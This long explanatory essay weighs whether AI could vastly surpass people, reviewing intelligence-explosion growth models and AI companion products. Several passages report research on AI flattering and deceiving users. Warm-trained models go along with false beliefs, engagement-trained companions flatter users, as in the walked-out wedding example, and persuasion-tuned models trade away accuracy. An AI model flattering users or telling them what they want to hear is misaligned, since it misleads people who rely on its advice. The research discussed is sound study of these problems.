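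An AI can't make a thousand times fewer errors than people where people are already close to the lowest possible error, as in weather forecasting and probably in much forecasting of world events. Medicine and the other experimental sciences fall between these fields and those with the most room for improvement. An AI might have ideas there that no person would have had for a century, as Einstein did about Mercury's orbit, but it would still have to wait for the results of its experiments. Its largest advantage over people would be in its ideas, where the advantage is hardest to measure.

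ForecastBench could test Narayanan and Kapoor's view fairly soon. If several companies' models overtake the superforecasters and then level off at nearly the same score, while still improving at everything else, that score is probably close to the lowest possible. If the scores keep falling, people were never near that limit. In mathematics, the most telling result would be a proof that settles a famous problem but that no one can shorten and specialists still can't follow after several years of trying. In medicine, researchers could compare the share of AI-designed drugs that succeed in human trials with the usual one in ten. If half succeeded, it would mean that human designers had been missing a great deal, although each trial would still take years.

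## Whether AI that improves AI would keep widening the gap

Because AI experiments run on computers, a capable system could quickly help build a more capable successor. If Good and Wang are right about this loop, AI's lead over people will keep growing after human researchers run out of ideas for extending it, and may grow faster and faster.

People use "recursive self-improvement" for everything from an AI that writes some code for its makers to one that designs its successor alone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) asks more narrowly whether AI progress could keep speeding up if the number of human researchers and the number of chips stayed the same, which it calls self-sustaining acceleration. Automating research isn't enough to guarantee this. A company might hand all its research to AI and still see progress slow down, because each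 improvement is harder to find than the last. I. J. Good overlooked this when he wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

### What AI takes over and what stays slow

Staff at AI companies write code, prepare training data, run experiments, find faults and decide what to try next. AI has made the most progress on writing code. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. Some staff at leading companies now delegate all their coding.

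AI is also getting better at the rest of the job. In Anthropic's own comparison, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, its model Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers on 64% of research decisions in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Finding faults is harder, and OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging problems that take experienced researchers hours or days to solve.

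AI's help with AI development mostly speeds up software improvements, such as training methods that need less compute or cheaper ways to run a model. A company can use a better model to help develop the next one almost at once. AI can also help design chips, but a new generation of chips needs factories, which take years to build.

A loop of AI improving AI could be powerful because software is easy to copy. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at research and cost about as much to run as it does today, one leading company's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. Even at the current pace of efficiency gains, that workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

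Other parts of the work would stay slow. A large training run can take three months or more, and extra researchers can't do much to speed it up. Uneven progress would also limit the gains. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI makes one of them a thousand times more efficient. The other still needs as much compute as before, so the company saves slightly less than half of the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of training than others, so they expect "growth spurts" that stall when the less improved parts use most of the compute.

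### The simplest growth model

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that several researchers have used for a loop in which AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*

- *A* is the level of AI software, usually the amount of work that a given set of chips can do.
- d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which that level rises.
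- *k* is a constant that sets the starting pace.
- *r* is the return to research. It combines two opposite effects of better software, which supplies more AI researchers but leaves fewer easy improvements for them to find.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *k* × *A*^(*r* − 1). Each time *A* doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(*r* − 1), so the next doubling takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long. Each doubling therefore takes about 0.81 times as long as the one before if *r* is 1.3, the same time if *r* is 1, and about 1.23 times as long if *r* is 0.7.

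These differences look small but they add up. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Return to research | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 9.7 months | 5.2 months | 1.8 months | 4.7 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 14.8 months | 27.6 months | 78 months | 30 years |

With a return of 1.3, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into about five years and four months. Mathematicians call the end of that period a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the software to become infinitely good, and he treats the equation as a guide only until factors it leaves out take effect.

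Ten doublings multiply *A* by 1,024, so even the slowest case ends with a thousandfold gain. The gap between AI and people would widen in all three cases, because human brains don't improve on this timescale. But *A* measures efficiency, so a thousandfold gain means that the same chips can do a thousand times as much of the same work. Ord therefore calls this kind of growth an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion". He thinks it may still be a lower bound on what could happen, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

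### Estimates of the return

AI has never done all of its own research, so nobody can observe the return directly. Researchers estimate it from years when people did the research, by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. If effort doubled once while efficiency doubled twice, the return was 2. This ratio isn't quite the exponent in Ord's equation, and it can give smaller or larger changes in doubling time than the table shows. But with either number, progress accelerates above 1 and slows below 1.

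Cunningham and colleagues put the ratio at about 1. They take a common estimate that training efficiency triples each year, and find that the number of staff and the compute for experiments have grown at roughly the same rate. The result depends heavily on the efficiency estimate. Other published estimates run from 1.5 times a year, for training small models, to 10 times, for all of a company's methods together. If research effort still triples each year, these give ratios of about 0.4 and 2.1. The growth in effort is also uncertain. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, so effort may now be growing much faster than before.

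Chan and colleagues rely on Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates of the return, which lie between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the return stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. They acknowledge that the data are limited and the model is simplified.

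The newest estimate comes from Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Tadepalli objects that the usual equation lets more researchers make up for less talent, which implies that enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research a chip can do on tasks that AI has already mastered, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

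In his model, efficiency alone can't sustain an explosion because the tasks people must still do limit overall progress. His formula gives the most that research output could grow if AI did unlimited work on the tasks it had mastered and people concentrated on the rest.

| Share of research tasks AI can do | Highest possible research output, compared with people alone |
|---|---|
| 25% | 2.1 times |
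| 50% | 5.9 times |
| 75% | 35 times |
| 90% | 370 times |

Capability alone isn't enough either, because a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks. An explosion therefore requires both the capability return and the efficiency return to stay above 1. Tadepalli estimates the capability return at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), using METR's time horizons and the distribution of research task lengths. He estimates the efficiency return at 1.07 (interval 0.45 to 2.52). When he drew values at random from the uncertain inputs, 49% of the draws produced an explosion.

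That result leaves the question open, but a better estimate of how fast efficiency improves would help answer it. Among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, none led to an explosion, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest did. Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments and training, so the true chance may be lower.

### Thorstad's objection

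The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that believers in an intelligence explosion assume the growth they need to prove. David Chalmers, for example, argued in 2010 that if a more intelligent system is proportionately better at designing intelligent systems, a series of successors could soon become far more intelligent than people. Thorstad accepts this reasoning but asks why anyone should expect the proportional improvement to continue over many generations. Genewein and colleagues cite him when they call sustained growth of this kind a strong assumption.

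His best-known evidence is that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues calculated that keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. If chipmakers needed that many more researchers just to keep a steady pace, it seems unlikely that a machine could speed up its own progress for long.

The 18-fold rise in researchers is weaker evidence against an accelerating loop than it sounds, however. Over those four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers doubled about four times, so the return was about 5, far above the threshold. If the number of researchers had grown in proportion to the improvement in chips, it would have increased about two million times, and chipmakers needed only an 18-fold increase. Ideas that get harder to find slow the loop, but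 they stop it from accelerating only if the difficulty grows faster than the workforce.

Thorstad also points out that computers have become exponentially faster while their performance at tasks such as chess has improved in roughly equal steps. Ord replies to claims of this kind that the shape of the growth depends on the unit. A chess rating is the logarithm of a player's winning odds, so the same progress looks steady in ratings and exponential in odds. Thorstad could answer that if we don't know the right unit of intelligence, we can't claim that intelligence will grow exponentially either. That seems right, and it is why most of the models measure efficiency instead of intelligence.

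The part of the objection that remains is about the burden of proof. The estimates of the return cover about a decade of research, nearly all of it by people. For an explosion to make AI vastly more intelligent than any human, the return would have to stay high far outside that range, after AI had made many of the easier improvements, and nobody has evidence yet about whether it would.

### Whether experiments would run short of chips

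Testing new ideas in AI research takes compute. By one estimate, OpenAI spent about 90% of its 2024 research compute on experiments and about 10% on the final training of its models. A company with 1,000 researchers and a million chips can give each person 1,000 chips for experiments. If it adds a million AI researchers without buying more chips, each researcher gets about one, and some of the chips are needed to run the AIs.

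Sceptics about an intelligence explosion conclude that many extra researchers would mostly be waiting for compute. Those who expect one think the researchers would adapt. They could choose their experiments more carefully, look for bugs before using any compute, and test ideas on small models that need few chips. Both descriptions fit how laboratories work today, so the question is how far extra researchers can make up for limited compute.

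In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate whether limited compute would prevent an intelligence explosion, from how companies' use of researchers and compute changed with their relative prices. On the limited data available, it would if useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, but it may not if experiments can stay small. Whitfill and Wu are also among Cunningham's co-authors, and that team calls the findings inconclusive.

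Some evidence suggests that small experiments mislead. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that training efficiency had improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models but only about 1.5 for small ones, so a new method's value may show up only at a scale that few experiments can reach. A new method may also be useless without enough compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithm quality. A laboratory with 100 units of compute and algorithms at level 50 has a capability of 5,000. Raising the algorithms to level 100 doubles its capability, but raising them further, even to a million, adds nothing.

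But the pattern may exist because laboratories have been building larger and larger computers and so looked for methods that work well on them. With compute fixed, AI researchers might look for different methods. Chan and colleagues also report that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and they think better extrapolation is plausible.

A large laboratory could help settle this dispute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of research labour and compute and comparing their progress, perhaps using AI agents as the labour to reduce costs. A cheaper version would ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

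Companies can also loosen the limit by spending the money they earn from better AI on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this in a fuller model, but such expansion can happen only as fast as construction allows, and people can obstruct it. At least 20 American data-centre projects fell through in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

### How an explosion could stall

Ord's main addition to these models is the generation time, which is how long one round of improvement takes. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a company has to design, train and test a model before that model can help with the next one.

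Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory, described the most extreme case in 1985. Suppose AI does the research that doubles the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. This result depends on each generation taking half as long as the last. Ord proves that there is no singularity if the generation time can't fall below some minimum, however much each generation improves on the one before.

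He thinks such a minimum is very likely. Some loops take seconds, such as a model rewriting the software around it, but they improve only a small part of the system. Improving pretraining takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

Growth could be fast even if each generation takes a minimum amount of time. If a generation took three months and each doubled the efficiency of software, efficiency would rise sixteenfold in a year, compared with about threefold now. Ord expects progress to speed up as AI takes over the work, then continue at a fast, steady exponential rate, and finally level off. He notes that even without an intelligence explosion, research that ran ten times faster would produce a decade of progress at today's rate every year.

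The level at which progress stops matters more for a claim about a thousandfold lead. Ord lists several ceilings that an intelligence explosion might hit before it reached the limits of what any mind can do. The best possible neural network may fall well short of the best possible mind on the same chips, and silicon may fall well short of what physics allows. Training data may lack some knowledge, especially things people know but have never put into words. The AI that starts the process may also have a weakness that its successors inherit. Two explosions could therefore end at very different levels. According to Genewein and colleagues, growth in finite systems usually slows long before a singularity, but nobody knows where that would happen for AI research.

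The improvement may also be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help AI to improve algorithms from the broad ones that most people need. An AI could become extraordinarily good at making training cheaper, which is easy to score, while its advice or scientific judgement improved slowly because good data and reliable checks were lacking. It would still keep improving AI, since that needs only the narrow skills. Other easily checked skills, such as mathematics and programming, might also improve quickly. The broad skills would catch up if a narrow system discovered a method that helps everywhere, such as a way for models to learn from very few examples.

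Some measures could reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. As a system's error rate falls to zero, the average time between its mistakes rises to infinity, which means only that it gets every answer right. Ord thinks METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task tested, but might still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

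This makes an explosion hard to recognise while it is happening. Ord imagines a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the one after that. In many economists' models, those figures would be a sign of a coming singularity, but if growth kept rising by ten percentage points a month, there would never be one. A return measured over a short period is some evidence about the future, but it can't show what will happen at levels nobody has reached.

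### What laboratories have measured so far

According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. These are the most direct published figures on how much research AI is taking over.

One weakness of the figure is that Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Companies also tend to hand over the easiest tasks first, so the next quarter of the work may take longer to hand over than the last. The share of work that AI does also doesn't measure the speed of research, and Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. That isn't surprising under Tadepalli's formula, in which AI that mastered a quarter of the tasks could at most about double research output, even with unlimited AI labour. However, Anthropic's share of work isn't the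 same as Tadepalli's share of tasks.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close the loop is to sustaining itself. They found that each additional point on Epoch's capability index has gone with about 15% more effective compute. If the return to research is 1, the loop can sustain itself only if each point adds at least 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have crossed the threshold if switching models had made its research 15% more productive.

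They then estimated the actual gain per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI sped up engineers at all. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff reported being about four times as productive with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, but Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very probably overestimated. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point.

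They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough but seems to be strengthening. That conclusion depends on the return to research. If the return were 1.9, the top of the range Chan and colleagues cite, the threshold would fall to about 8% a point, and the staff's estimate would already exceed it. I wouldn't read too much into either number, since both come from rough surveys and a model that may leave something out.

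Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold, but they think the newest systems are probably getting close. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, as well as Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Clark and Pachocki know their companies' unpublished results, but their companies also gain from the belief that AI is about to become far more powerful. The group calls the evidence preliminary and claims only that an explosion is possible and serious enough to prepare for. Some of the trends they cite suggest, tentatively, that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

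The pace of AI progress may not reveal when AI self-improvement has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the process with a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. AI research could pass that threshold before anyone sees an acceleration, just as an epidemic can pass it while there are still few cases. More money and chips can also produce rapid progress while the number is still below 1.

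### From human level to far beyond it

Forecasters have generally been more cautious than the laboratories. In an August 2025 METR study, experts gave a median chance of 20% that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its successor without human help. These forecasts are compatible, because an AI could build its successor alone but take as long as people do.

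Some forecasts have since moved to earlier dates. The AI Futures Project, which had estimated that superintelligence would arrive in one to ten years, published an update in November 2026 titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" (listed in the references of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026). If that forecast is right, the proposition will be tested soon.

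AI Impacts has asked machine-learning researchers how likely it is that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years, and within thirty years, of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That starting point is a stricter standard than AGI. The median answers in the 2022 survey were 10% for two years and 60% for thirty, compared with 10% and 50% in 2016.

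A typical respondent in 2022 expected AI to take between two and thirty years to go from human level to vastly superior, and thought there was a substantial chance that it would take longer or never happen. In the 2016 survey, researchers also judged the argument that AI doing AI research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. About 29% thought the argument was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% thought the chances were about even, and half thought it unlikely.

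These surveys have limits. The 2022 one closed before the release of ChatGPT, and only about one in six of the researchers invited replied. Expertise in building models also doesn't make someone good at forecasting decades ahead. The question left "vastly better" undefined, so one respondent may have pictured a machine that does every job somewhat better and much faster than the best professional, while another may have pictured something closer to Son's comparison, in which people are to the machine as goldfish are to people.

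## Whether a companion or virtual person would have that intelligence

If AI does become vastly more intelligent than people, the first such system will be a model in a laboratory's data centre. Companies that make AI companions have had little reason to offer that intelligence, because many of their customers want something else.

### The models behind the characters

Character.AI, which once promised superintelligence to everyone, turned to other companies' models in 2024. In a statement reproduced by Willison, the company said this would free resources for post-training, in which a developer adapts an existing model to its own purpose. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that one of the results, PipSqueak 2, became the default for free accounts in late April 2026, and that Character.AI promised stronger character consistency and better memory. Those qualities matter more for playing a character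 than for doing science. The name doesn't show which model PipSqueak 2 is built on, but Blockchain News, summarising the company's blog, described the first PipSqueak as part of a move to open-source models.

Replika, which dates from 2017, says it combines its own language models, other companies' models and scripted dialogue, but does not name the models. In early 2022 it reportedly ran on a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights, less than 1% of the size of GPT-3, which had been available for more than a year. The company rebuilt the product in 2026 and describes the new version in terms of its lifelike avatars, natural voice, video calls and memory. Its chief executive does not claim to lead on intelligence. Klochko (2026) wrote in *AI isn’t the problem, it just forgot real life*, "Everyone else is building AI that thinks. We're building AI that cares."

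Elon Musk's company xAI trains its own frontier models, so it doesn't need anyone's permission to put its best one into companions such as Ani, an anime character it added to its Grok app in July 2025. But Grok is a family of models of different sizes, and speed matters in spoken chat, so the companions may not use the best model.

Access to a good model is probably less of an obstacle than it seems. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. If that is still roughly true, a companion company willing to pay could offer a model close to the frontier.

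Customers might not welcome a more intelligent companion. When OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025, it planned to withdraw GPT-4o, which was weaker on nearly every test. Users protested, and within days OpenAI agreed to keep GPT-4o for paying customers. When the company moved to retire it again in early 2026, some users tried to rebuild it on their own computers, Fortune (2026) reported. Character.AI's users were as unhappy with PipSqueak 2. The top comment on the company's own feedback thread, quoted by 404 Media, called the model "way over dramatic", and others complained of repetition and poor memory. People who talk to the same character every day evidently notice a change in its manner at once, but they have fewer chances to notice that the model has become better at mathematics.

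According to TBPN Digest (2025), Replika founder Eugenia Kuyda predicts that most people will have one AI for work and another for emotional support and daily life, and she thinks the second is much harder to build. If she is right, a vastly intelligent assistant and a beloved companion could remain separate products for years.

### A share of the world's chips

In *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (Shazeer and Wang, 2023), an interview with Sarah Wang of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Character.AI co-founder Noam Shazeer estimated how much AI everyone on Earth could have. He assumed two million H100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, each doing about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Divided among eight billion people, that is a quarter of a trillion operations a second each. A model with 100 billion weights needs about two operations per weight to produce each piece of a word, so each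 person's share would generate roughly one word a second, continuously.

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's total stock of AI chips had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s and was growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it would have reached about 45 million by late 2026.

| | Shazeer's sum, September 2023 | The same sum, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, counted as H100s | 2 million | about 45 million |
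| Operations per second, all chips | 2 × 10²¹ | 4.5 × 10²² |
| People | 8 billion | 8.3 billion |
| Operations per second for each person | 250 billion | about 5.4 trillion |
| Words per second from a model with 100 billion weights | about 1 | about 20 |

Twenty words a second is about eight times as fast as people talk. The estimate is high because chips rarely reach their peak speed and companies use many of them for training and other work. Still, small talk needs only a fraction of one person's share. Shazeer estimated that an operation costs about 10⁻¹⁸ dollars. At that price, an hour of the companion's speech, about 9,000 words, would cost about a quarter of a cent, ignoring the cost of rereading the conversation before each reply.

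The share looks much smaller once the model has to reason. If a frontier model needs ten times as much calculation per word and writes 10,000 words of reasoning before it answers a hard question, one person's share would take about 83 minutes to produce the answer. Wang said in 2023 that Character.AI's daily users spent two hours a day on the platform. If everyone used their whole day's share in two hours, the wait would fall to seven minutes, which is fine for a medical question but too slow for banter.

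Comparing spending leads to a similar conclusion. OpenAI's median researcher was using agents worth $2,400 a day in October 2026. Someone who pays $20 a month for a companion spends about 67 cents a day, or 1/3,600 as much. If the cost of a fixed amount of AI work keeps falling fourfold a year, that subscription would buy as much AI work as the researcher was using in about six years. By then the laboratories would presumably be running stronger systems, so a companion could surpass today's best systems and still be well behind the best of its own time.

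None of this is a barrier in principle. A company could have a small, fast model handle the conversation and send the occasional hard question to a frontier model, with the character promising to come back to it later. On those questions, the companion would be as intelligent as the frontier model. This arrangement would depend heavily on how well the small model recognised hard questions, particularly those the user mentioned only in passing.

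### Warmth and accuracy

Companions are designed to be warm, and there is some evidence that training a model to be warm makes it less accurate. The main study is *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), from the Oxford Internet Institute. Nature published a revised version in April 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

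They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style without changing its content. They then gave five models extra training, called fine-tuning, on the warmer replies. The smallest model had eight billion weights and the largest was GPT-4o. They tested the original and warm versions on questions with known answers about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

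The warm versions made more errors on all four, with increases of 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.4 points, or about 60% more errors than before. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but increases that large occurred only for particular models and conditions.

Those conditions resemble ordinary conversations with a companion. When the user mentioned being sad, the gap in error rates between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models were more likely to go along with it, and their error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The gap was 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy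 and increase sycophancy* (2026), most models dismiss the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack, while a warmer model calls coughing "an interesting response".

The warm models still did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and school mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that training a model to be warm also makes it more likely to avoid contradicting people, because the two tend to appear together in the human writing models learn from. A companion might therefore be able to give the right answer and still not give it.

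To check whether warmth, rather than the extra training, caused the drop in accuracy, the researchers also trained models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. In the preprint, this control covered two models, and the cold version beat the warm one by a statistically significant margin in about 90% of conditions. The published version added GPT-4o, and the figure fell to 79%. Its title also makes a weaker claim, with "can reduce accuracy" replacing "makes them less reliable".

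Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this explanation. They rebuilt the training set with 15,870 conversations from the same public source and trained three small models on the original replies, with their tone unchanged. These models also got worse, sometimes more than the models trained on warm replies. One model's score on a mathematics test fell from 82% to 55% after neutral training and to 59% after warm training. They attribute the declines to a mismatch between the training data, which are long chats, and the tests, which are mostly single questions.

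This reply is only partly convincing. All of the models that Shi and colleagues trained had seven or eight billion weights, and the model that lost general knowledge in the Oxford experiment was also the smallest there. Small models may be easier to damage. When Shi and colleagues used 4,803 examples that matched the tests more closely, warm training did little harm to factual accuracy, as they had predicted. But even with these examples, all three models scored lower after warm training on a test of honesty, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise says it believes. In the worst case, the score fell from 50% to 27%.

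More usefully, they found that a developer can vary the tone. When GPT-4o-mini was told to be warm at all times, its score on general knowledge fell from 73% to 62%. It did better when told to be warm about feelings and direct about facts than under any other instructions they tried. They also trained models to use a firm tone when a user pressed a false opinion. This more than doubled how often Llama, Meta's open model, resisted agreeing, but only from 3.7% to 9.6% of cases. This suggests that warmth needn't make a companion much less accurate, but that getting it to contradict people takes separate work.

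Nobody has published the same experiment on the strongest models of 2026. A loss of seven points wouldn't bring a vastly superhuman system down to the human level, but the loss would be largest on the subjects a lonely or unhappy person is likely to raise.

### Trained to keep people talking

A companion's intelligence probably depends more on how its company scores it during training than on its tone. Reinforcement learning makes a model better at whatever earns a high score, and companion companies tend to reward something other than correct answers.

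According to Blockchain News, Character.AI judged its new open-source models in 2025 partly by a 14% rise in how many light users came back. CHAI, a rival, treats engagement as the measure of performance in its promotional material, where it claims that its most active users can train AI "with performance almost 2x the engagement rate" of its own systems. Replika uses its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to fine-tune its model. Kuyda said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda* that her product was meant to make people "feel a certain way" after a conversation, not to answer questions.

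Suppose a man asks his companion whether he was wrong to walk out of his sister's wedding. If it answers honestly that he was and that he should ring her, he closes the app after four minutes and rings her. If it flatters him by saying anyone would have done the same, then asks what else she has done to him over the years, they talk for an hour. A company that trains the companion to keep users talking longer will get the flattering answer more often, though nobody there wanted bad advice. Training on users' votes has the same problem if he likes the flattering answer better.

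People seem to prefer chatbots that flatter them. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in Science in which chatbots were 49% more likely than people to affirm the user's view. Participants who got advice from a flattering chatbot became more convinced they were right and less willing to apologise. They preferred it to blunter models even when its advice was bad.

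In 2023, Shazeer told Wang that an AI doctor would take a long time to launch because its makers would have to be very careful about false information. An AI friend, he said, was entertainment: "it makes things up. That's a feature." This makes sense for fiction, but it removes most of the commercial pressure to be right, a pressure that has helped make coding models strong.

A model could become superhuman at holding a person's attention. It could learn from millions of conversations which remarks bring people back the next day, without becoming good at anything else they care about.

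### How far ahead AI is in social skill

The ability a companion uses most is understanding and responding to people. Shazeer expected it to improve along with AI's other abilities. "Just make the thing smarter, it's going to have a better theory of mind," he said, meaning a better grasp of what other people believe and want. Psychologists have tested parts of this ability, and AI already does better than people on several of the tests.

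In a 2025 study in Communications Psychology, Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, five standard tests of emotional intelligence. In a typical question, a colleague has taken credit for Michael's idea, and the test-taker must pick his most effective response from a list, which is to talk to his superior. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for the people in the original validation studies. GPT-4 also wrote new questions for the same tests, and when 467 people took both sets, the new questions proved about as difficult as the old.

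A lead of 25 points is large, and these weren't especially strong models. But experts or earlier test-takers decided which answers count as right, so a perfect score means full agreement with human judgement. The tests also measure knowledge of what Michael should do, which is easier to acquire from books than the tact to help a real person in his position who is shouting.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025), of the University of California, San Diego, ran the imitation game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge held two text conversations at once for five minutes, one with a person and one with a machine, and then said which was the person. Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time. They chose Meta's largest Llama model 56% of the time, about as often as they chose the person.

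On the chess scale, 73% corresponds to a rating gap of about 170 points, a clear advantage but far smaller than Stockfish's lead over Carlsen. The test also rewards seeming human, so a machine that answered every question brilliantly would lose. GPT-4.5 scored 73% when the researchers told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, but only 36% without that instruction. To pass as human, the character had to be less impressive than the model behind it. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that turns the user's statements into questions, scored 23%, slightly more than GPT-4o without a persona.

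Persuasion comes closest to a measure that isn't capped at the human level. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, from Britain's AI Security Institute and Oxford University, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI wouldn't pull far ahead of trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Giving to charity isn't clearly against the giver's interests, so this result doesn't refute their prediction, but anyone who thought good canvassers were near the limit of persuasion would have expected a smaller gap.

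Money has a true zero, so "three times" has a plain meaning here. Three times is also far less than a thousand times. Even the most persuasive conceivable fundraiser couldn't collect more than people have to give.

An earlier experiment by Hackenburg's group, with nearly 77,000 people in Britain and 19 language models, suggests how the lead arises. Post-training aimed at persuasion raised a model's persuasive effect by up to 51%, while making models larger or tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, but the accuracy of those claims fell as persuasiveness rose. As with warmth, training improved the intended effect on the listener without protecting accuracy.

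A companion can remember its user, which gives it an advantage over a frontier model that has never met that person. Shazeer complained in 2023 that his company's characters were supposed to be lifelong friends but remembered only the last half hour, and he wanted them to know "a billion things about you". A companion that kept every conversation for ten years, and could find the right one when it mattered, would know some facts about a person better than a spouse does. That could improve its advice more than another step up in general ability, and it is perhaps the one way a companion might surpass the laboratories' best systems. The complaints about PipSqueak 2's memory suggest that this kind of memory is still hard to build.

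### Seeming intelligent

A user judges a companion by its conversation, and a pleasant manner may make it seem cleverer than it is. In a 2014 experiment, the psychologist Adam Waytz and colleagues put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove themselves, some rode in a self-driving car, and some rode in the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a voice. Those who rode with Iris had more trust that their car would perform competently than those in the other self-driving car, though both cars drove the same way.

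Juliana Schroeder and Nicholas Epley reported in 2015 that employers rated job candidates as more intelligent when they heard the candidates make their case than when they read the same words. A companion app that moves from text to speech, as many have, could likewise seem somewhat more intelligent without any change to its model.

A human-like manner doesn't always help, though. Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford found in 2025 that users prefer less human-like replies from language models in many settings. Readers also associate human-like text with low status, which people don't usually expect of a highly intelligent mind. In a separate 2025 experiment, Clara Colombatto and colleagues asked 410 people what mental states they thought a language model had, then let them revise their answers to some questions after seeing its advice. People who thought the model was intelligent took more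 of its advice, while those who credited it with feelings and experiences took, if anything, less. Seeming intelligent is apparently different from seeming like a person, and a companion may be designed to seem like a person.

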